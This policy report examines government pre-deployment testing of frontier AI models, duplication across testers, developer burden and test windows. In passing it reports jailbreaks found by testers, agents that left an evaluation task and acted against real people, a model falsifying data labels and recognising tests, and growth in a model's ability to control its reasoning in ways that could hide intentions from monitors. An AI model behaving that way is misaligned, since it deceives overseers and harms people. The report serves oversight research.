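# Testing one AI model for many governments: duplication, developer burden and mutual recognition

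## Who tests frontier AI models before release, and on what authority

In a pre-deployment test, an outside body evaluates an AI model before the developer releases it to the public. Governments ask for such tests on frontier models, the most capable current general-purpose models, and several have set up institutes with technical staff to evaluate them. The developer gives the institute access to a finished or nearly finished model. The institute sets the model tasks, records how far it gets, and reports to the developer and to its own government.

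The United States and the United Kingdom have tested some models before release since 2024, in parallel and each with its own access. More governments now want to do the same, and since August 2026 the European Commission has had legal powers to evaluate models. A developer with one model and one launch date may therefore end up answering much the same questions from several testers. Whether that is wasteful depends partly on who the testers are, what authority gives them access to the model, and how much of another government's testing each government will accept.

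### What a test involves and why governments want one

In July 2026, for example, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had released the model a week before the institutes published their results, so this was not strictly a pre-deployment test. But the company had not yet released the weights, the file of parameters that lets anyone run the model on their own machines.

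UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two main tests of hacking ability. In the first, the testers gave the model 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, and measured how far it got towards a working attack. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the most capable models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average. In the second, the model attacked a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average over ten attempts and finished the attack once, while the leading US models averaged 28.5 steps. The testers had switched off the US models' safeguards (the refusals and filters that customers meet) to measure the models'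 underlying ability.

A government that learns of such an ability only after release has few options, because customers already have the model and nobody can take back any public weights. Before release, the developer can still strengthen the safeguards or hold the model, and officials can warn the people who would have to defend against it. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* attributes a similar motive to officials in Washington, who wanted to understand the security implications of new models before they reached the market. Governments also have national security expertise that companies lack. In *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, Microsoft, which has testing partnerships with the US and the UK, cites this expertise as a benefit of the work. Unlike the developer, a government institute also has no financial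 stake in the result.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit UK AISI with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment evaluations. This is some evidence that outside testers catch what developers miss, but the count does not show how serious the flaws were or whether a second institute would have found the same ones.

### The US–UK pattern

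The US and UK governments agreed in April 2024 to work together on testing advanced models, including at least one joint test, according to The Verge's *US and UK will work together to test AI models*. They carried out two joint tests that year, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1. Each government's institute had its own access to the model and ran its own tests, and the two then shared their findings, so the developer still had to work with two testers.

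### Access by agreement

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the US Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute under the Biden administration, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI in June 2025 (ARI, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025). In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that agencies have followed the order unevenly. NIST did follow it, officially renaming the body the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), although NIST's list of its recent work still includes an assessment under the name CAISI.

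CAISI's authority to test models depends on developers' consent. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center's mandate as making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. CAISI has agreements with five developers. Those with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024, and the Commerce Department has since renegotiated them. CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Axios reported that the agreements cover evaluation both before and after release.

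NIST also charges CAISI with representing US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". A foreign institute that wants to partner with CAISI is therefore dealing with a body instructed to resist some regulation that the institute's own government may want to impose. The Kimi K3 evaluation shows that CAISI and a foreign institute can still work together, at least on a Chinese model.

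The White House has added to this arrangement without making any of it compulsory. In May, the administration was considering a pre-clearance system for new models, according to press reports cited by Axios. In August, it finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced US models. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the framework came weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems.

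On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called it "morally binding". *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) both class its contents as voluntary commitments. The text is one page long. Its core is "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and it refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it and told reporters it was only "a start".

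The accord seems to change little for government testers, because it is a promise by companies to police themselves and gives no government a right of access to a model. The signatories also differ from the five companies that had testing agreements with CAISI in May. Microsoft had an agreement but did not sign the accord, while Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but had no agreement. In practice, developers may face private auditors as well as government testers. The White House has since launched a Super Intelligence Force to carry out the accord, and under its plan the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. If such a body ran or commissioned its own tests, foreign governments would have to decide how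 much weight to give the results.

Of the two testers, UK AISI has been evaluating models longer, since November 2023 according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its access also depends on agreements with developers. UK AISI lists a research partnership with Google DeepMind and the British government's memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, which include commitments to work with the institute. It has no legal power to make a company share a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that only legislation would change that.

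In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had finished their reviews. This was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). The developers had broken no law, and UK AISI could only wait.

A tester can also suspend its own testing. UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations in the summer of 2026, after AI agents in one of them went outside their task and took sustained action against real people. It was able to resume most evaluation activity by 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A government that relied entirely on UK AISI for such results would have had none during the pause, which is one argument for having more than one tester.

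Both institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The other members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore. Members compare tools and methods and run exercises together. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) introduces their first guidance on best practice, completed in July 2026. A member still needs an agreement with the developer, or a law, to get access to an unreleased model, and the agreements described above are all with the US or UK government.

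### Access by law

Unlike both institutes, the European Commission has had the power since 2 August 2026 to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Article 92 allows its AI Office to evaluate a model to check compliance when the provider has supplied insufficient information, or to investigate systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale harms from the most capable models. For these evaluations, the Commission can request access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. It can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

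These powers are strong, but a provider does not need the Commission's approval before it puts a general-purpose model on the European market, and the Commission has no duty to test every model. The voluntary arrangements go further in one respect, because they are meant to give testers access before launch. Whether the Commission could use another government's tests in place of its own depends on EU law and on what those tests contain.

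Australia may join the compulsory side. It has a proposed law, but a proposal obliges no developer to hand over anything.

### The call for mandatory testing and the British refusal

On 22 September 2026 the Dutch government published a joint statement by leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission. The Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, headed the list. Friedrich Merz of Germany, Mark Carney of Canada and Ursula von der Leyen for the Commission also signed, as did the prime ministers of Australia, Spain, the Netherlands and Singapore. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, sets out the three requirements:

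- AI companies should adopt transparent safety measures, including mandatory testing before launch and assessment by qualified external experts with enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional bodies should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and see that countries in every region can draw on scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should build on the mechanisms they already have and consider founding an international body. It would write standards, check that they are kept, and call states together once AI reaches levels of capability agreed beforehand.

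The signatories want tests to be compulsory, but they do not ask every government to run its own. The "qualified external experts" could be a single institute or a private firm, and the wish for trusted evaluation in every region makes more sense if countries share results than if each builds a laboratory. On this reading, the signatories are asking for usable evidence as much as for access.

The US, China, the UK, France, Japan and India did not sign. Most frontier developers are based in the US and China, and the US and the UK are the governments with established arrangements for early access. Apart from the Commission, the governments asking for mandatory tests therefore have little direct power over the companies whose models would be tested, and their main leverage is access to their own markets.

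The British position became more explicit on 6 December, when the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. He told the BBC's *Sunday with Laura Kuenssberg* that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), the reasoning is that frontier development is concentrated in the US and China, so a British law alone would have limited effect and could lead to Britain losing access to overseas technology.

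The point about limited effect is correct for development, since Parliament cannot stop a company in California from training a model, but it is weaker for sales. A country can require a test before a product is sold to its residents, even if it is made abroad, and the EU's powers over models work through the European market in much this way. The fear of losing access is a guess about how developers would respond. It seems reasonable for a market of Britain's size, but it is weaker after September, when Britain lost early access for 17 days without having passed any law. A legal duty would at least have forced the developers to weigh the White House's request against their British business, though Reynolds may still be right that they would have put the request first.

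### What one government can accept from another

Governments that want evidence about the same model can each collect their own or use one another's. Using another government's test can mean at least three things, which the Kimi K3 evaluation helps to distinguish.

The least demanding form of recognition is to accept another government's **test data**, the record of what the testers did and how the model responded. For Kimi K3, this includes one completed network attack in ten attempts, within a limit of 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes). A government that accepts only the data saves the cost of running the test and still draws its own conclusions, but it needs to know the test conditions. UK AISI and CAISI ran only a selection of tests on Kimi K3 because of how the model was hosted, and they estimated its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark, so the margin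 of error is wide.

An **assessment of risk** is a judgement about what the data mean. The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself, if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. They added that real networks may be harder to attack, because the simulated one had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Another government could accept every number and still disagree about the risk, for instance because it believes that many of its hospitals and town councils are no better defended than the simulation.

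Finally, the **decision on release** determines whether the developer may put the model on the market, and on what conditions. An authority has to weigh the danger against the benefits to its own economy and decide how much danger its public should bear. A foreign authority has no mandate to make those judgments on its behalf. An authority that accepts another government's decision also accepts, in effect, the assessment and data behind it.

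At each of these levels, an authority can accept another's work in two ways. Under *reliance*, it uses the work as evidence but makes its own decision. It can ask for more evidence, repeat a test it doubts, or set the work aside, and it needs no promise of the same treatment in return. Under *mutual recognition*, the parties agree in advance to accept each other's tests or certificates in place of their own. Developers gain much more from recognition because they can count on not repeating the test, but the authority gives up the ability to reopen the matter whenever it has doubts about a particular model.

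| What passes between governments | Under reliance | Under mutual recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Test data | The receiving authority studies the results and may rerun the tests | It accepts the results without rerunning them, and makes its own assessment |
| Assessment of risk | It treats the foreign judgement as one piece of evidence | It adopts the foreign judgement in place of its own |
| Decision on release | It takes note of the foreign decision and then decides for itself | A clearance in one jurisdiction counts as a clearance in the other |

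The US–UK arrangement is a light form of reliance, since the institutes share their findings but each still runs its own tests. Governments can hardly recognise each other's release decisions, because they make almost none. CAISI and UK AISI test by agreement and issue no licences. The Commission can order a model off the European market, but it does not approve models for entry. For now, governments that want to spare developers repeated work can exchange only test data and risk assessments.

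## What one government test demands of a developer

When governments share test data or risk assessments, a developer saves only the work it would otherwise have repeated for each of them. Some steps in a test don't need repeating, because the developer can show the same result to every tester. The work that each additional tester adds therefore depends on which steps the developer has to repeat.

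The most detailed accounts of those steps are OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), which the companies published on the same day in September. Both companies present the work as a success and mention the effort it took mostly in passing. They describe months of joint work on safeguards as well as tests of particular models, so the work they did is probably near the upper end of what a government would ask for.

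### The steps of a test

A test starts with a legal agreement between the developer and the government on what the institute may see, how it must protect the material and what it may publish. Developers typically use bespoke contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, according to Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*. One agreement can cover many models, so in principle the developer negotiates once per government, but a change of policy can reopen the text. CAISI's earlier agreements, for example, were renegotiated to reflect new directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*. The US agreements also allow testing in classified environments, which any other government would have to arrange under its own secrecy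 rules.

The institute then needs accounts set up differently from an ordinary customer's. OpenAI's systems ban users who appear to be attacking its safeguards. UK AISI's testers had to attack them, so the company switched off the bans for them as part of what it calls "bespoke work" on customisation and security. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* also mentions guarantees that the developer will not log the tests. A developer that kept the questions could train a later model on them, even by accident.

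The tester's own computers also need checking. OpenAI has reported that Irregular, a private testing partner, ran evaluations in a misconfigured environment that let the models reach the public internet. OpenAI is now trying to strengthen outside testers' environments, and checking them is likely to become a larger part of setting up each new tester.

Next, the developer has to decide which version of the model to hand over. A model usually goes through several versions before launch, and testers may not receive the one that customers get. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that it had given outside assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model (versions saved during development) as well as the final launch candidates. Testers can start sooner with an early version, but they then have to confirm their results on the later one, and the developer has to support both.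 If all the testers start together, the developer can make this choice once. A government that joins late may get a different version, which would make its results harder to compare with the others.

Testers usually want a safeguards-reduced model too, meaning one with its refusals or filters weakened or removed. NIST reports that developers frequently supply such models to CAISI. UK AISI asks for one alongside the version meant for release. It also asks for the ability to turn safeguards on and off and to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on data the institute chooses. Anthropic supplied models ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected, so that testers could develop an attack on the weakest version and then refine it against stronger defences.

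A developer makes a safeguards-reduced model by changing the final stages of its training, and every institute can use the same one. But OpenAI also built custom test configurations in response to UK AISI's findings, and an institute with different findings would presumably want different configurations.

The documents are easier to reuse. Anthropic gave its government testers details of its safeguard architecture, lists of known vulnerabilities, and its content policies, including the specific requests they prohibit. OpenAI shared its internal guidance on biological misuse and let UK AISI read the reasoning of the AI models that monitor for it. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies provided non-public tools and safeguard details. Most of this material already existed for the companies' own use, but a developer must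 still decide what each government may see and remove the rest.

Staff time is much harder to share between testers than documents are, because each institute will have its own questions. The people who can answer them are also likely to be busy preparing the launch. UK AISI wants regular technical discussions, before and during a test, with the people at the company who know most about evaluating the model. OpenAI's teams met UK AISI's about once a week from May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August. Anthropic kept daily communication channels open during critical phases.

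When a tester reports a problem, the developer has to work out whether it is real, how serious it is and who should deal with it. OpenAI did this for more than a dozen detailed reports from UK AISI. Some led to product changes, some to changes in policy enforcement, and some to more training for its classifiers, the programs that detect harmful content.

Some flaws take much more work to fix than others. CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and at first thought that attackers could not exploit them. It then combined them with a method for hijacking AI agents and succeeded in about half of its attempts. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. Anthropic restructured its safeguard architecture after government testers found a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across many harmful requests. Such repairs should not count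 as part of the burden of testing, because the flaws already existed and a criminal might have found them first. If a second institute reports the same flaw, the developer has to spend time recognising it but does not have to repair it again.

Finally, the developer usually reads the tester's report before publication. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a review of private assessors' reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The contract excerpts require OpenAI's written approval and treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. A government might refuse to give a company that much control over its publications, but someone at the company would still have to read each draft.

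The table sorts the steps by how often the work recurs.

| Step | Once, however many testers | Once per tester | For each tester and each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal agreement | Standard draft terms | Negotiation and signature | Amendments, if any |
| Accounts and security | The special access route | Checks on the institute's staff and systems | Opening and configuring accounts |
| Model version | Choosing the version | – | Supporting another version for a late tester |
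| Safeguards-reduced model | Training it | – | Custom configurations |
| Technical documents | Writing them | Deciding what the institute may see | Clearing and sending the new ones |
| Staff support | Written guidance | Introducing the institute to the systems | Meetings and questions |
| Findings | – | – | Checking and discussing each report |
| Fixes | Repairing each flaw | – | Helping the institute to retest |
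| Publication | – | Agreeing the rules | Reading the draft |

The first column contains most of the expensive engineering, and the last contains most of the conversation. A developer with six models a year, each examined by ten testers, does the work in the last column 60 times a year.

### Three levels of access

The work at each step also depends on how much access testers get. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into what testers can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. It combines these into three access levels, all of which assume a test of at least 20 working days.

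At level 1, testers have black-box access, meaning they can question the model and read its answers but cannot look inside it. They still get much more than a customer does, including a safeguards-reduced model, checkpoints from training, the model's written reasoning and the ability to switch off filters. The developer also supplies some basic information, such as the standing instructions it gives the model and the sensitive topics its training data covered. Charnock and colleagues expect this level to reveal only obvious vulnerabilities, because the result depends heavily on which questions the tester thinks to ask. The developer's work is mainly setting up accounts and configurations and providing staff time.

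Level 2 adds grey-box access, a limited view of the model's workings. Testers can fine-tune the model, change how it selects its words, and see the probability it gave to each piece of text it produced. With these probabilities, they need fewer attempts to estimate how often the model gives a dangerous answer than black-box testers, who have to ask repeatedly and count the results. Fine-tuning gives testers a better idea of the most a determined attacker could get out of the model.

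Part of the burden of level 2 is that it can expose sensitive information. With enough probabilities, an outsider can work out some of the model's size and architecture, and the developer must also protect the record of successful attacks. Charnock and colleagues still consider frontier companies clearly able to provide this level today. CAISI and UK AISI already had parts of it in 2025, including the scores that Anthropic's classifiers gave to each exchange.

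White-box access, at level 3, lets testers observe and change the model's activations (the signals that pass through it as it works) and use its gradients, which show how a change inside the model would affect its output. Testers can also retrain the model towards their own objective, and they receive a detailed breakdown of the training data and the developer's full internal test reports. Such access can reveal abilities or behaviour that questioning alone cannot. Researchers have found white-box methods the most useful for this purpose on open models, but Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried them on a closed model.

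The main danger is that testers could reconstruct parts of the model, possibly even its weights. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping the model on its own servers and giving testers access through an interface, or by bringing them on site, but must then build the interface or supervise the visitors.

Charnock and colleagues believe that their levels match three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily sign to show compliance with the AI Act. On their reading, signatories should give outside evaluators at least level 1 access, although they acknowledge that the code leaves room for disagreement.

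When several institutes test a model, the level of access affects which work the developer must repeat for each one. A fine-tuning interface built for one institute can serve the next, so giving ten institutes deeper access need not take ten times the resources. Deeper access can also partly make up for a short test. But the developer still has to vet each institute and monitor its use of the interface, and this work grows with the depth of access.

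### Two remedies for limited staff

Money does not immediately solve the staffing problem. Charnock and colleagues point out that a company may have nobody with experience of setting up such access securely, or the staff who do may not have time. They suggest two remedies.

The first is standard protocols, so that developers and testers spend less time negotiating terms. One existing standard, AEF-1, sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) partly serves the same purpose. OpenAI now asks evaluators to run at least a baseline test through Codex, its coding agent. It also gives them written advice on elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full ability, and can reuse that advice for every evaluator.

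But a protocol written by the developer lets the company influence how others test its products. An institute that tests five companies' models would also still have to learn five protocols. Common standards would be better for both sides, but in August 2025 they hardly existed. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the leading developers' industry body, attributes inconsistent test designs and hard-to-compare results to the lack of technical standards.

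The other remedy, borrowed from outside assessments in other industries, is a dedicated liaison, a person or team at the company who manages communication and coordinates the test. A liaison can schedule meetings, track documents and notice when a second institute asks a question the first already asked. This would spare engineers much routine work, but it would not help much with a new technical question about a safeguard, which still has to go to whoever built it.

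The US commerce secretary has made CAISI the industry's primary point of contact within the government for testing commercial AI systems, and experts from other agencies can take part in its evaluations. A developer can therefore deal with several interested US agencies through one body, but no comparable body exists for dealing with several countries.

### Adding up the hours

The companies' accounts give no staff hours or costs for a government test. Neither do the Frontier Model Forum or Charnock and colleagues, although the Forum says that comprehensively replicating a developer's tests takes substantial time and computing resources. OpenAI mentions more than 5,000 hours of testing, but that figure covers three campaigns to test its biological safeguards and does not measure staff time spent working with governments.

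Without real figures, a simple formula can at least show what drives the total. Let N be the number of testers, s the hours of set-up for each tester in a year, M the number of models tested, and v the hours that each tester requires for each model. The developer's hours in a year are then

H = N(s + Mv)

Suppose that s is 400, M is 6 and v is 150, which are invented numbers. One tester then requires 1,300 hours, with 400 for set-up and 900 for work on models. The table shows how the total changes with more testers and with some ways of saving time.

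| Arrangement | Calculation | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Two full testers | 2 × (400 + 6 × 150) | 2,600 |
| Ten full testers | 10 × (400 + 6 × 150) | 13,000 |
| Ten full testers, half the set-up | 10 × (200 + 6 × 150) | 11,000 |
| Ten full testers, half the hours per model | 10 × (400 + 6 × 75) | 8,500 |
| One full tester, nine governments that read its report | 1,300 + 9 × 6 × 10 | 1,840 |

The last row assumes that each of the nine governments reading the report takes up ten hours of the developer's time per model, mostly for questions about it. At 1,700 working hours per person a year, ten governments running full tests would occupy between seven and eight people at the developer, while one government running tests and nine reading the report would occupy about one.

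Standard contracts reduce s, but cutting an hour from v saves six times as much time, because v recurs with every model. A developer that wants to limit the burden should therefore focus more on the meetings and configurations for each launch than on the legal agreement. A government can help by testing lightly where it has little reason for concern. Early on, UK AISI planned to start with automated tests and bring in experts only if the results were surprising. It also designed its tests and drafted its reports before it received the model, which spared the developer much of the preparation.

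Ten hours per reader may be too few. When OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, it asked outside assessors to review its methods and results rather than repeat its experiments, which would have taken too many resources. OpenAI says even this review took several weeks of sharing evidence and collecting recommendations. But even if each reading government took 50 hours per model, the total would be 4,000 hours, still less than a third of the time needed for ten full tests.

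The formula leaves out computing costs and work that the developer does once for all testers, such as training the safeguards-reduced model. It also treats all testers alike, although an institute with white-box access would need far more support than one with a few accounts. Finally, it spreads the hours over a year, although they are concentrated before launches. With ten testers, each launch would require 1,500 hours of work, about what eleven people can do in a month.

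### What companies have said about the burden

The best-known complaint came from Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, who told Politico in 2024 that AI companies could not be "jumping through hoops in each and every single different jurisdiction", and that Meta's principal relationship was with the US institute. Politico reported that neither Meta nor OpenAI had given the British institute access to its next models before release. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the same outlet that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Meta had barely begun such testing when Clegg objected to it, so his remark is better evidence of what the company feared than of the actual burden.

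Companies that have since worked with both institutes sound much more positive. OpenAI says that continuing collaborations can yield more than one-off tests before a launch, and Anthropic encourages other developers to take part. Microsoft has described testing as essential to trust in advanced AI. Clark has called third-party testing "a really important part of the AI ecosystem", according to a 2026 commentary from CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank. However, this praise is for two well-staffed institutes, and it does not show that the companies would welcome eight more.

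Developers have remained critical of overlapping rules. In an August 2025 letter, OpenAI asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if it had a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI, or had signed the EU's code. The letter concerned state regulation, not government tests, but the principle would easily apply to tests too. California, Illinois and New York have since taken a similar approach, letting developers satisfy state requirements by complying with qualifying federal ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*.

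The CEPA commentary warns that companies could face "a patchwork of overlapping evaluation regimes" if every government develops its own standards. Its author held a Google-sponsored policy fellowship, but the concern is not confined to industry. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) supports strong regulation but expects companies to resist providing access in many tailored ways or waiting through several rounds of tests that produce the same evidence.

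Belfield also gives the main reply to the complaint. Only a few companies can train frontier models, and he argues that complying with regulation would cost them a small fraction of what they spend on development. The invented figures support him. At $300 an hour, ten full testers would cost a developer $3.9 million a year in staff time, less than half of one per cent of the cost of a single billion-dollar training run. In its letter to California about state rules, OpenAI conceded that "large firms can absorb those costs" but said that young companies often cannot.

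This argument seems right about money for the leading developers, but it is less convincing about staff. A company can hire a liaison within weeks, but hiring someone who knows how its newest safeguards work takes longer, and an extra tester takes that person's time from the launch or from the safeguards themselves. Smaller developers face both problems, because each tester needs as many hours of staff time from a small company as from a large one. If ten governments each insisted on a full test, a new entrant with 50 employees would need roughly the same seven or eight people as OpenAI.

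## Test windows and launch dates

Even a developer with enough staff to support ten testers has to fit all the testing in before the launch. In recent releases, outside testers have had from three days to more than five weeks with a model, and the published figures rarely show how long a particular government had.

### How long testers have had

In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, published developers' answers about the longest continuous access they had given any outside evaluator before a release. OpenAI reported more than two weeks and at most three for GPT-5. Google DeepMind reported between three and five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and xAI more than five for Grok 4. Anthropic gave UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private organisation that tests models for deception, less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and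 colleagues. UK AISI received an early snapshot, or checkpoint, of the model on 22 September 2025.

The longer windows may not have gone to governments. OpenAI named CAISI and UK AISI among nine testers of GPT-5, and either institute may have had less time than the maximum. Google DeepMind and xAI did not name their testers. The only other government body named in the survey was an academy under China's industry ministry, which Z.ai, the developer of GLM-4.6, listed without saying how long it had access. Testers could also do more in a week at some companies than at others, because Google DeepMind and xAI limited how many requests they could send, while Z.ai set no limit.

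OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo tested the model for three days. On two of those days, Apollo had high-speed access to a version with visible reasoning. UK AISI also tested Astra's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers and users intend, but OpenAI does not say how long those tests took.

In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 only to selected partners. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards. UK AISI tested early snapshots of Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that UK AISI also tested the final launch version of Fable 5 for at least about two days. Quartz (2026) lists the US government as another tester before launch.

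| Model | Reported access for outside testers | Governments named as testers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | Longest: over 2 weeks, up to 3 | US, UK |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Longest: over 3 weeks, up to 5 | None |
| Grok 4 (2025) | Longest: over 5 weeks | None |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | UK AISI and Apollo: under a week | UK |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (2026) | UK AISI: early snapshots, then about 2 days or more on the final Fable 5 | US, UK |
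| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Apollo: 3 days | UK |

Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 working days is considered appropriate for most model evaluations. Grok 4 met that standard for at least one tester and Gemini 2.5 Pro may have, but GPT-5 did not. In the US, President Trump signed an order in June 2026 asking companies to submit their most powerful models for voluntary government review 30 days before release, according to Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*. Thirty calendar days is about the same as 20 working days, so the EU and the US are asking for similar windows.

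### Why the window is short

Developers often keep changing a model until shortly before launch. Charnock and colleagues warn that if testers have 20 working days, the model may change so much in that time that the testers end up describing a different model from the one launched.

Late training can change the behaviour that testers want to measure. OpenAI tested how well Astra could control its written reasoning on request, for example by avoiding certain words. A model that is good at this might be able to hide its intentions from the monitors that read its reasoning. Astra succeeded in 60.9% of cases at one typical length of reasoning, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The ability grew especially during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. A tester with a snapshot from early in that stage would have underestimated the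 ability.

Safeguards can change even later than the model, because many are separate programs around it. When Fable 5's filters detect a request about hacking, an older and weaker model answers instead. A tester with the unprotected model can measure how well it hacks but can't test whether those filters work.

Competition makes developers reluctant to delay releasing a finished model so that others can test it. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 less than three weeks later. If another developer had finished a model the day Fable 5 was released and given testers four weeks before launch, it would have launched after OpenAI's announcement.

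A developer has a usable model well before it has a final one. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had deployed GPT-5 widely among its own staff before outside tests finished. If a version is good enough for thousands of employees to work with, it is probably good enough for outside testers to start on. OpenAI itself also spent "multiple weeks" looking for weaknesses in GPT-5.6, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 in limited preview pending US goverment sign off*. Outside testers are therefore short of time partly because of when the developer chooses to give them access.

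### What testers lose in a short window

Charnock and colleagues write that testers with three weeks or less usually have no time to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed. They can try standard prompts and known attacks, which tend to reveal only the obvious problems. Short windows limit elicitation most, because it takes many rounds of trial and error.

Money can make up for some of this, because a tester who can afford enough computing power can run thousands of attempts at once and so do more in a week. In July 2026 UK AISI warned that low-budget tests may understate a model's hacking ability and that the most informative tests may be expensive, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

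But Apollo's three days with Astra show the limits of this. In one test, Apollo checked whether the model would falsify data labels in a simulated research task. It did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo also made 20,000 control runs, so it had plenty of data. But in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at a higher one, Astra showed in its reasoning that it knew it was in a test. Given this awareness and the short window, Apollo concluded that the low rates of bad behaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. It would have needed more convincing tests, which take time to design even when a tester has plenty of computers.

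For long tasks, the number of runs still matters. In a UK AISI test, Mythos 5 completed an attack on a simulated company network in six of ten attempts. That result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 31% to 83% (a 95% Wilson interval). Sixty successes in 100 attempts would narrow the range to between 50% and 69%. UK AISI has published a tool called optstop, which it says continues a test where the result is still uncertain and stops where the estimate is precise enough.

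Testers can still find serious flaws in a short window. In April 2026, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5's safeguards after six hours of expert work. Within a few hours of testing the final version of Fable 5, it found a way to get answers to single hacking questions, and after about two days it had extended the method to longer tasks. But when a tester finds nothing in three days, it is hard to know whether the model is safe or the tester needed another week.

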